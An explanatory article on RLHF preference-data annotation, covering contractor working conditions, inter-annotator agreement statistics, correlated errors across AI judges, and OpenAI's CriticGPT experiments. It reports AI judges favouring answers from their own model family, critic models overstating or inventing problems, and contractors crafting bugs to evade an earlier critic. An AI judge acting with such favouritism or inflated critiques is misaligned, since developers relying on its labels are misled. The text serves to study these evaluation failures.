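# AI assistance for the people who label preference data: reliability and oversight

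## How paid annotators produce preference data, and where AI enters the work

Preference data records people's judgements about which of several AI-written answers is best. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use this data to train their models through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the people who make these judgements are contract workers. The general term for them is annotator, but their job titles include rater, labeller, evaluator and AI trainer.

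Developers need annotators because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert adds that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. That advantage shrinks when the answers are long programs or specialist legal analyses. Some developers now build AI tools into the task, and some annotators use a separate chatbot without mentioning it.

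### From a conversation to a label

In September 2026 the journalist Joseph Cox reported, from leaked documents, that hundreds of contractors read and rate real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI under the code name Project Lily (*Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox 2026). A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees a user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, and sometimes a summary of the user's earlier requests. The contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. According to one instruction guide, answers should reflect the user's intent, help accurately and read as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training the chatbot to flatter users less and to stop describing itself as if it were human.

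The summary in the middle stage determines what the annotator rates the answers against, so two careful annotators who understand the request differently may well rank the same answers differently.

OpenAI told Cox that before contractors read conversations, it runs them through Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. On its page about the model, OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and can remove too much or too little when there is little context. The guide tells contractors to escalate any personal information that gets through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI did not answer when Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and pointed to a help page only after publication. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses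 human review, for users who switch the setting on.

Companies seldom publish how they turn such ratings into training data. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and names the HelpSteer datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA as the largest recent public releases. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure for one of these in detail in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They took prompts that real users had typed into chatbots, used two different models to generate a pair of answers to each, and had three to five annotators judge each pair independently. Each annotator rated the pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The scale had no zero, though annotators could declare both answers invalid. Annotators could search the web to check facts, but the rules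 barred them from using language models.

The researchers then merged the judgements by averaging the three scores closest to one another and rounding the result. Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3. The first three average about −1.7, so the dataset records −2, "the first answer is better", and the score does not reflect the two people who preferred the second answer. If even the three closest scores lay more than two points apart, the researchers dropped the comparison because they thought the task was too subjective or somebody had missed something important.

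Annotation produces a preference label, which records that annotators judged one answer better than another. Lambert points out that even when both answers are wrong, the label still carries information if one is less wrong.

### From labels to a trained model

Developers don't usually train the chatbot on the labels directly. They first fit a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, its estimate of how much people would like the answer. The standard way to connect these numbers to annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert writes as follows:

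P(i ≻ j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Here i and j are two answers to the same prompt, with scores r_i and r_j, and P(i ≻ j) is the probability that a judge prefers i to j. The number e, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms. The logistic (or sigmoid) function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, the model predicts that a judge will prefer the first about 73% of the time, and scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction. Equal scores give 50%. The model treats human choices as noisy, so an occasional odd label doesn't contradict it.

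Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices annotators actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces this quantity, the loss:

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

In the example with scores of 2 and 1, the loss is about 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring answer and about 1.31 if they chose the other one. In the second case, training adjusts the scores more, in the direction that would reverse their order.

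The training loss has no term for how the annotator reached the choice, so an expert's considered verdict, a guess made with thirty seconds left on the timer and a label copied from a chatbot all count the same. Much of the detail annotators supply also disappears at this stage. In early work, Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then, by Lambert's account, reduced each one to a choice between two answers.

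In the final step, the main model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A bias in the annotators' labels can therefore affect many answers beyond the pairs they compared. If annotators tend to prefer long answers, the reward model will tend to give longer answers higher scores, and the main model will gradually write longer answers. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting habits and flattery among the biases that reach finished models this way.

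### The contract workforce

An AI developer typically buys labels from a vendor that recruits and manages annotators. The two sides agree on long written instructions, and the vendor delivers the data in weekly batches. Lambert's example of a small contract runs about six weeks and costs around $500,000, and the buyer expects to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones.

Vendors may themselves get workers through other companies. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviews with 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors. One of these, GlobalLogic, employs some people itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, so someone who rates AI output for Google may have two companies between them and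 Google.

Several people also handle the work within a single project. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a Verge feature, which the Chinese portal 凤凰网 republished in translation as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some wrote rubrics, which are detailed checklists of what a good answer must contain. Others graded the rubrics or used them to judge a chatbot's answers. Reviewers then checked the results. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client", and contracts forbade anyone who worked out its identity from telling even their colleagues.

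Pay varies too widely for an average to be very informative. The workers in the union's survey reported a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals, advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts in January 2026, and claimed an average of $86, according to Fortune (2026). By August it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is roughly $133 a day each, or about an hour and a half of work at the January average, so either many of them work few hours or the typical rate is lower than the average Mercor claimed. In early December 2026, advertised rates in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour for roles open to US residents, according to *The AI Training Rate Card* from the job board AITraining.jobs.

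The survey and the advertisements measure different things. The union recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted dissatisfied workers, and many of them compare chatbot answers but also rate search results or moderate content. Advertised rates leave out unpaid time. Two thirds of the union's respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

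Working conditions also affect the labels. More than half of the workers with a target time per task told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that it was often too short to do the task accurately. A former worker at Outlier, another platform, described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Vendors also measure quality. Telus, for instance, scores its raters weekly on quality-control tasks. But only 14% of respondents thought that the standards they had to meet were completely clear. According to the same report, Google used to encourage raters to pass specialist answers to somebody else if they lacked the necessary expertise, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

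Mercor tracks its contractors with Insightful, a program that logs their working time to the second and monitors what they do on their computers. Time the software classes as unproductive can be deducted from their pay. One screenwriter told Dzieza that he switched it off while reading instructions to make his recorded times look faster, and kept working unpaid when he ran over the time limit. Anyone who uses such records to judge how carefully people worked, or to set the next time limit, will be relying on times that the existing limits have distorted.

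### Five places where AI enters

AI can come into this work before, during or after the annotator's judgement, and it can also take the annotator's place.

- A model fills in a label or a draft in advance, such as the summary of the user's request in a task like Project Lily's, and the annotator accepts or changes it.
- A model shows the annotator a critique of an answer, or evidence about it, while they are still deciding. OpenAI has built a critic model of this kind for contractors who review code.
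- Software routes each comparison to a person or to a model, so some labels involve no annotator at all.
- A model checks finished work for errors, carelessness or machine-written text, and flags suspect items for a reviewer.
- An annotator consults a chatbot and doesn't disclose it, which vendors forbid and have dismissed people for.

A pre-filled label or a critique can change an annotator's mind, but the developer knows what it showed the annotator and can compare the results with those of people who worked without it. When annotators use a chatbot without disclosing it, the developer has no such record and may unknowingly pay for the chatbot's judgement instead of an independent human one.

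Developers want AI help with labeling partly to reduce cost and partly to get labels faster. Labels lose value quickly because developers prefer comparisons between answers from the current version of their own model, or a closely related one, and the model may have changed by the time a slow project delivers its data. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that they never use in a final model.

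Some answers are also difficult to compare. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree to compare scientific answers, and professional experience to compare code. Such people are scarcer and more expensive, and even they can miss an error buried in a long answer. An assistant, meaning an AI system whose output the annotator sees while labelling, might point out the error. The hope is that a person with an assistant will judge more accurately than either would alone, but experiments are needed to test this.

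Some developers skip the annotators and let a model supply the preferences, especially when they can't afford a vendor. Lambert writes that nobody outside the largest companies knows the balance of human and AI labels behind their latest models. Wang and colleagues gave two reasons for using human annotators. GPT-4, which several earlier datasets had used as the judge, reached 86% accuracy on a test of preference judgements, well below the best reward models trained on human labels, and it tended to favour answers that resembled its own. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its accuracy is weak evidence about current models. Its bias towards its own style is a more lasting concern, because a developer could end up training a model on that model's own preferences. Wang and colleagues also observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists despite having the strongest models.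 That is only indirect evidence that human labels are worth the money, but Project Lily suggests that OpenAI still thought they were in September 2026.

### Reliability, validity and Cohen's kappa

To tell whether AI assistance improves the labels, a developer needs a way to measure their quality. Reliability is how consistently the same item gets the same label, whether from different annotators or from one annotator on two occasions. Validity is whether the label measures what it is meant to measure. If the aim is to find the more accurate answer, an annotator who always picks the longer one produces labels that are perfectly reliable but not very valid.

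The most direct check on validity is to compare labels with a reference answer, one that the checker treats as correct. Researchers often call it the ground truth or a gold label. A sum has an obvious reference answer. A choice between two short stories does not, and developers collect preferences largely for tasks of the second sort. So they often report reliability instead, and the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

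κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each chose labels at their usual rates but without regard to the item. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs. They both choose answer A on 45 pairs and answer B on 35. They disagree on the other 20, each choosing A on 10 of them. Each has chosen A 55 times, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.60. Now suppose they both choose A on 80 pairs, never both choose B, and split the 20 disagreements evenly again. They still agree on 80% of the pairs, but each has chosen A 90 times. Two people who nearly always choose A will often agree even without looking at the answers, so chance agreement rises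 to 0.82 and kappa falls to about −0.11.

Plain kappa gives every disagreement the same weight. For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted version, in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two scores. On a scale from 0 to 4, a disagreement between 0 and 4 carries sixteen times the penalty of one between 0 and 1.

NVIDIA's researchers measured agreement between annotators with weighted kappa, and their results varied widely with how the data was handled. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), about 1,000 US annotators hired through the vendor Scale AI scored answers for helpfulness, and weighted kappa was 0.465. The vendor then put each annotation through at least two human reviews and automated checks, and removed the work of people it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with the others. Kappa rose to 0.706. The later dataset by Wang and colleagues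 reached 0.890, which they attribute partly to stricter recruitment and partly to filtering out unusual scores and disputed comparisons. Some of the people removed were no doubt careless, but others may have seen something the majority missed, and removing either group raises kappa.

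## Why agreement among AI-assisted annotators does not show that they are right

Reviewers usually treat agreement among annotators as a sign that the label is right. This is reasonable if each annotator reached the answer separately, but less so if they all saw the same AI suggestion first, because one bad suggestion can lead them all to the same wrong label.

Developers judge labels largely by whether annotators agree. But agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the annotators' errors are mostly independent, meaning that one annotator's mistake on an item doesn't make another's more likely. A shared assistant makes their errors less independent, so agreement can rise while the labels get worse. Whether this happens depends on how accurate the assistant is and how closely annotators follow it.

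### What developers infer from agreement

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, call it a fundamental assumption of annotation that data are reliable when several annotators agree on the labels. They based a test on this assumption, replacing one person's labels in a group with a language model's and recalculating Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to Cohen's kappa that can handle more than two annotators and missing labels. A model passes if the group's agreement barely changes. The model they tested passed on film ratings but not on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For matters of taste, matching the group may be all that a developer wants. But a model could also pass by making the same mistakes as the other annotators.

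Other researchers infer quality from agreement more directly. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked a model's annotations of 25 records of AI agents at work. They agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6% of the time, and the paper concludes that the model's annotations are comparable in quality to the experts'. That inference is safe only if the experts formed their views before seeing the model's annotations. NVIDIA also treats agreement as a sign of quality when it drops disputed comparisons and removes annotators who often disagree with the rest.

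### Why independence matters

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

Suppose three annotators each pick the better of two answers 75% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

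0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.844

Suppose three annotators work independently, and each picks the better of two answers 75% of the time. Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. If each answer is equally likely to be the better one, kappa is 0.25. A quality checker would probably call that agreement poor, yet the majority label is right 84.4% of the time.

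If all three annotators use the same assistant, also right 75% of the time, and copy its answer on every item, they agree on everything and kappa is 1. But the labels are still right only 75% of the time, because all three annotators are repeating the same answer.

Real annotators probably fall somewhere in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a classic model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. The middle row below applies it to annotators who each copy the assistant on a random half of the items and judge the rest independently.

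| Share of items copied | Pairwise agreement | Kappa | Accuracy of one annotator | Accuracy of the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.25 | 75% | 84.4% |
| Half | 71.9% | 0.44 | 75% | 79.7% |
| All | 100% | 1 | 75% | 75% |

Nobody in this example becomes a worse judge. The loss comes entirely from the vote, which can no longer cancel out individual mistakes.

Unanimous labels also become less trustworthy. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the probability that a unanimous verdict is right when K independent advisers are each right with probability p:

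1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^K)

When three independent annotators, each 75% accurate at choosing between two responses, all agree, their label is right 96.4% of the time. If all three instead copy an AI that is 75% accurate, their shared label is right only 75% of the time, and someone who sees only the agreed labels can't tell which group produced them. Sasahara and colleagues suggest looking for a "dissent deficit", meaning less disagreement than independent judges of the same ability would produce. The three independent annotators should split on about 56% of items, so if a similar group hardly ever splits, something is probably linking their judgements. Easy items also produce agreement, so a developer has to account for difficulty first.

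Annotators who never communicate can still make correlated errors, because they may have read the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same noisy room. The encyclopedia entry lists these as common causes that push votes in the same direction. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors often share a single body of evidence rather than direct contact with the truth. Adding jurors then helps the group read the evidence correctly, but if the evidence is misleading, it makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

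People can agree on wrong answers even without an assistant. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered 50 multiple-choice questions about the process behind an AI model's written reasoning. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same answer, far more agreement than chance would produce, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. The text had misled them in the same way. So 84.4% is an optimistic figure for real annotators, whose errors already overlap, and the practical question is how much more an assistant makes them overlap.

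### How closely people follow a shared assistant

AI suggestions can make annotators agree more often. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), all five annotators agreed on 8% of items when they worked unaided, and on 38% when GPT-4's suggested labels were already highlighted on the text. That result alone doesn't show whether the extra agreement was on correct labels. To find out, researchers need items with reference answers. Google DeepMind used such items to measure over-reliance on a fact-checking assistant.

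The best evidence that people can resist a model's errors comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards language models' predictions, but Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models after accounting for movement towards the true outcome. However, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and were not shown the models' answers, so an annotator who sees a model's suggestion and has five minutes to decide has far less chance to resist it.

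Filtering out annotators who disagree with the others can make labels less reliable. If four annotators accept a bad suggestion and one rejects it, the one who was right becomes the outlier. A vendor that removes frequent dissenters would gradually select for people who accept the assistant's suggestions.

One way to keep annotators' judgments independent is to delay the assistant. The annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) revealed the model's labels only after annotators had committed to their own. The labels could still alert annotators to things they had overlooked, and the project kept a record of what each person thought before seeing them. But annotators have to do all the work first, so this arrangement can't save the time that a pre-filled label saves.

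### Different models, similar mistakes

Giving annotators different assistants does less to restore their independence than one would expect, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The same is true if annotators end up with different assistants because they secretly use whichever chatbot they like.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they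 had different developers and designs.

Newer work has found the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this overlap into a number of independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the effective number of votes is:

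n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 were worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges of the same kind would never raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if they had been independent. Sets of ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, according to an estimate that treats the people as interchangeable.

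Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with most people wasn't always clearly wrong. But Kohli got a similar result on RewardBench, a set of preference comparisons with definite reference answers. The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. Their majority was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. A majority of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.5% of the time.

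Models can agree closely with each other without reflecting what people prefer. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 comparisons from an Anthropic preference dataset, with two students on each. The students' preferences agreed with a kappa of 0.40. The study also inferred language models' preferences from which answer was more predictable under each model. Most of the model pairs compared had a kappa above 0.8, yet the models matched the students less well than the students matched each other. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and most of the pairs were two versions of the same model. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a leading model would prefer today, but it shows that labels can look more reliable without being closer to what people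 want.

### Judges that favour related models

Shared errors are a particular problem when the assistant comes from the same family as the model whose answers it judges, meaning that one company developed both from similar designs or data. This is usually the case when a developer builds the assistant from its own latest model.

Favouritism is hard to measure, because a judge that often picks its own family's answers may be right about them. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, addressed this by comparing different judges on the same answers. They collected 9,312 judgements from four families of freely downloadable models and never let a model judge its own output. Answers from the Qwen family received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. The gap appeared in all four families, from 3.4 points for Llama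 to 8.4 for Gemma. Adding human judgements of quality to the analysis didn't reduce the effect.

A likely reason is familiarity. The judges could more easily predict text from their own model family. When the researchers adjusted for predictability, the measured favouritism fell by 61%, though they don't claim this proves the cause.

Other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) also adjusts for quality, and reports that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured models from their own families, by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than other judges were. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) detected no favouritism in any of the three families it examined. A developer therefore has to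 test each assistant on the task it will be used for to find out whether it has this bias.

Kim and colleagues describe another way that a model acting as a judge can overrate related models. If the judge relies on its own knowledge to decide what is correct, it will mark another model's mistake as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, even if it has no preference for a familiar style. In their tests, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

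### What random and systematic errors do to a reward model

A reward model can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random. Suppose people would truly prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, but each label has a probability e of being flipped by accident. The share of labels that favour A becomes:

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

If p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, then p′ is 0.68, so A is still preferred, but less strongly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from about 1.39 to 0.75. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, and describes a correction that divides the training loss by 1 − 2e to undo the shrinkage. At e = 0.5 the labels are random, so the divisor is zero and the correction can't be applied.

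Experiments broadly agree with the formula. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some training labels with arbitrary ones. Its reward model scored 80.4% on RewardBench with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half, and 53.2%, close to chance, with all of them. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Random errors still did some damage there, since the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39 as the share of swapped labels rose to half.

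Human errors aren't purely random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flipped label as depending on the content of the pair, so some comparisons produce more errors than others. As long as that chance stays below one half for a given pair, most labels still favor the better answer.

A consistent bias behaves differently. Suppose annotators, or the assistant they follow, give extra credit to some feature such as a confident tone. The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and the bias adds a term:

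log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = (r_A − r_B) + b(f_A − f_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the answers' true scores, f is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the strength of the bias. For the same pair, the true preference for A is 0.8 and the score gap is 1.39. If only B has the confident tone and b is 2, the log-odds fall to −0.61 and p′ falls to 0.35, so most labels favour the worse answer.

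Collecting more labels helps with random flips but makes this problem worse. With 101 labels on the pair, the majority would favour A more than 99.9% of the time in the random case and only about 0.1% in the biased one. The bias doesn't show up in the training loss, because a reward model that adds b to every confident answer's score fits the biased labels perfectly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues similarly that when annotators share working conditions, their bias pushes labels in a consistent direction, so the model learns it during ordinary training, and a larger dataset doesn't reliably prevent the model from amplifying it.

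An AI assistant is more likely than tired people to make systematic mistakes. If it favours text that resembles its own, it will do so across thousands of comparisons, and every annotator who trusts it will repeat that bias in their labels.

### When a good assistant improves the labels anyway

Developers can sometimes get more accurate labels by giving up independence. In the example with three annotators, if all three copy an assistant that is right 90% of the time, their labels are also right 90% of the time, compared with 84.4% when they vote independently. A larger group would narrow this gap, and five independent annotators at 75% would nearly close it, reaching 89.6%. But five annotators cost more than three, and on difficult technical answers even specialists may be right much less than 75% of the time.

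Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the roles of accuracy and independence. If two judges have error rates e₁ and e₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both are wrong on the same item is:

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Two judges who each err 25% of the time, independently of each other, are both wrong on 6.25% of items. Two judges who each err 10% of the time are both wrong less often, on 5.5% of items, even when their errors have a fairly high correlation of 0.5.

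Gorbett and colleagues saw this trade-off in tests of 15 models on five datasets. In one comparison, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when the models' verdicts were read another way. Reading verdicts from a model's internal activity instead of its written answers cut the share from 13.3% to 9.1%, entirely because the verdicts were more accurate. These results give developers a reason to choose an assistant first for its accuracy, and only then for how much its errors differ from the annotators'.

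People can benefit from such advice too. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made predictions, saw the predictions of three AI advisers, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy improved in most cases, whether or not the advisers agreed.

A developer can't tell from agreement whether an assistant is good. Annotators who all copy the same assistant have a kappa of 1, whether it is right 90% of the time or 60%. Where reference answers exist, the developer can check the labels against them. Where they don't, Gorbett and colleagues propose looking for contradictions. A judge that accepts both the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them, and two judges that both do so share an error. For preferences, a developer can show a judge the same two answers in the opposite order. When Awuni and colleagues did this, their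 judges chose a different winner 55.4% of the time. But an assistant that always picks the longer answer will pick it in either order, so this check would miss that kind of consistent bias, which is the kind a reward model learns best.

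## OpenAI's critic model for contractors who review code

CriticGPT is a language model that OpenAI trained to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI meant it for the contractors who produce its preference data, because a contractor who misses a bug may prefer the worse of two answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) described how they built the model and tested it with these contractors. Theirs was the first detailed public test of AI critiques with people who label data for a commercial chatbot. Contractors who used the critic found more of the real problems in the code than those who worked alone, but they also reported more problems that didn't exist.

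### The 2022 experiment with summaries

The idea came from an earlier OpenAI project, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which trained language models on critiques that people had written about summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The researchers then asked annotators to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by its own estimate of their helpfulness, and could copy any of them into their list with a click.

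Annotators who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. They might have been accepting bad critiques, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Annotators found 45% of these planted flaws with the critiques and 27% without. The writers also judged every criticism the annotators made of these summaries, and considered 71% valid when the annotators had the critiques and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as those people made unaided.

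The critiques also lowered the average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. But a lower rating for one answer doesn't show that people would choose better between two. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a comparison task, which is closer to preference labelling, and found it harder to work with.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that summaries were also an easy case, because people understand them well and need only about ten minutes to judge one.

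### Inserted bugs as reference answers

CriticGPT reads a user's question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes parts of the answer and comments on what is wrong with each. In one example, the user asks for a Python function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's location starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT points out that this is insecure because another folder could have a similar name. A file in "/safedir2", for instance, would pass the check. In the same critique, CriticGPT also objects that the function can open files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues note that it overstates how serious its other complaints are.

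To train a model to write good critiques, researchers need to know which critiques are right. This is difficult with ordinary answers because contractors may be unable to check an obscure claim, may not notice what a critique has missed, and may prefer a critique for its style. Many answers also contain no serious bug.

The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, a step they call tampering. The contractors then described each bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. These descriptions served as reference answers, so anyone could check whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug.

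To keep the bugs subtle, the researchers asked contractors to run an existing critic on the altered code and check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to find. They updated the critic twice during data collection, so contractors devised many of the bugs to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

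The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one taken from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained a nitpick (a small, unhelpful complaint) or an invented problem. The last rating was for overall quality relative to the other critiques. Contractors usually rated their own critique more generously than an independent rater did, though they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful than their own.

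Having a reference answer made the ratings more reliable. Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than about whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary, low-rated code was better overall, but agreement improved significantly when the code had an inserted bug with a description. Critics trained without any inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that noisier ratings caused this.

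The drawback is that the bugs contractors insert differ from the mistakes ChatGPT makes. Inserted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to spot, than the errors annotators had caught in ChatGPT's unaltered code. CriticGPT also learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A developer who tests a critic only on inserted bugs could therefore overestimate its performance on the code annotators actually see.

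### The trade-off between completeness and false alarms

OpenAI trained the critic with RLHF, as it had trained ChatGPT. It fitted the critic's reward model to the contractors' overall rankings of critiques. McAleese and colleagues estimate that without this training, a model would have needed around 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to find inserted bugs equally well.

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, but it is also more likely to include a false one. To control this balance, the researchers added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which works as follows:

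1. They force the critic to begin by quoting a passage from the answer, and sample four versions of the critique.
2. They keep the two versions that the reward model scores highest.
3. They force each of these to quote a further passage and sample four continuations of each, which gives eight new critiques.
4. They again keep the best two and repeat the process until they have completed four rounds.

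The first round produces four critiques and the other three produce eight each, for a total of 28. From these, the procedure picks the critique with the highest value of:

rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights

Here rm_score is the reward model's score for the critique, and num_highlights is the number of passages the critique quotes and comments on. LENGTH_MODIFIER, which the researchers choose, sets how much credit a critique gets for each additional comment.

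Suppose one critique scores 1.2 and has two comments, while another scores 0.9 and has four. With a modifier of 0.1, their totals are 1.4 and 1.3, so the procedure picks the shorter one. With a modifier of 0.2, the totals are 1.6 and 1.7, so it picks the longer one. A developer can change the modifier to make the critic report more or fewer problems without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave between two and five comments on average, and used the one that averaged four comments for most of their results.

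OpenAI's researchers don't know which setting of the critic would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have to collect a set of labels and train a model for each setting, which they considered too expensive. The best setting probably also depends on the annotators. A false alarm only wastes time for someone who checks every comment, but someone in a hurry may mark down a good answer because of it.

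### Contractors with and without the critic

The contractors in the test came from the same pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review each answer and write a critique. They could run the code and consult reference manuals.

For some tasks, the researchers pre-filled the contractor's form with CriticGPT's critique. Contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. Since the critique was there from the start, the form didn't record what a contractor would have noticed alone. Other contractors then rated the finished critiques without knowing whether a person, a model or both had written them.

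The researchers used two sets of code, one with inserted bugs and one with natural errors, which are mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own and an annotator had already caught during ordinary labelling. The measures of completeness and false alarms below come from the natural errors.

| Who wrote the critique | Bugs caught | Completeness | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|---|
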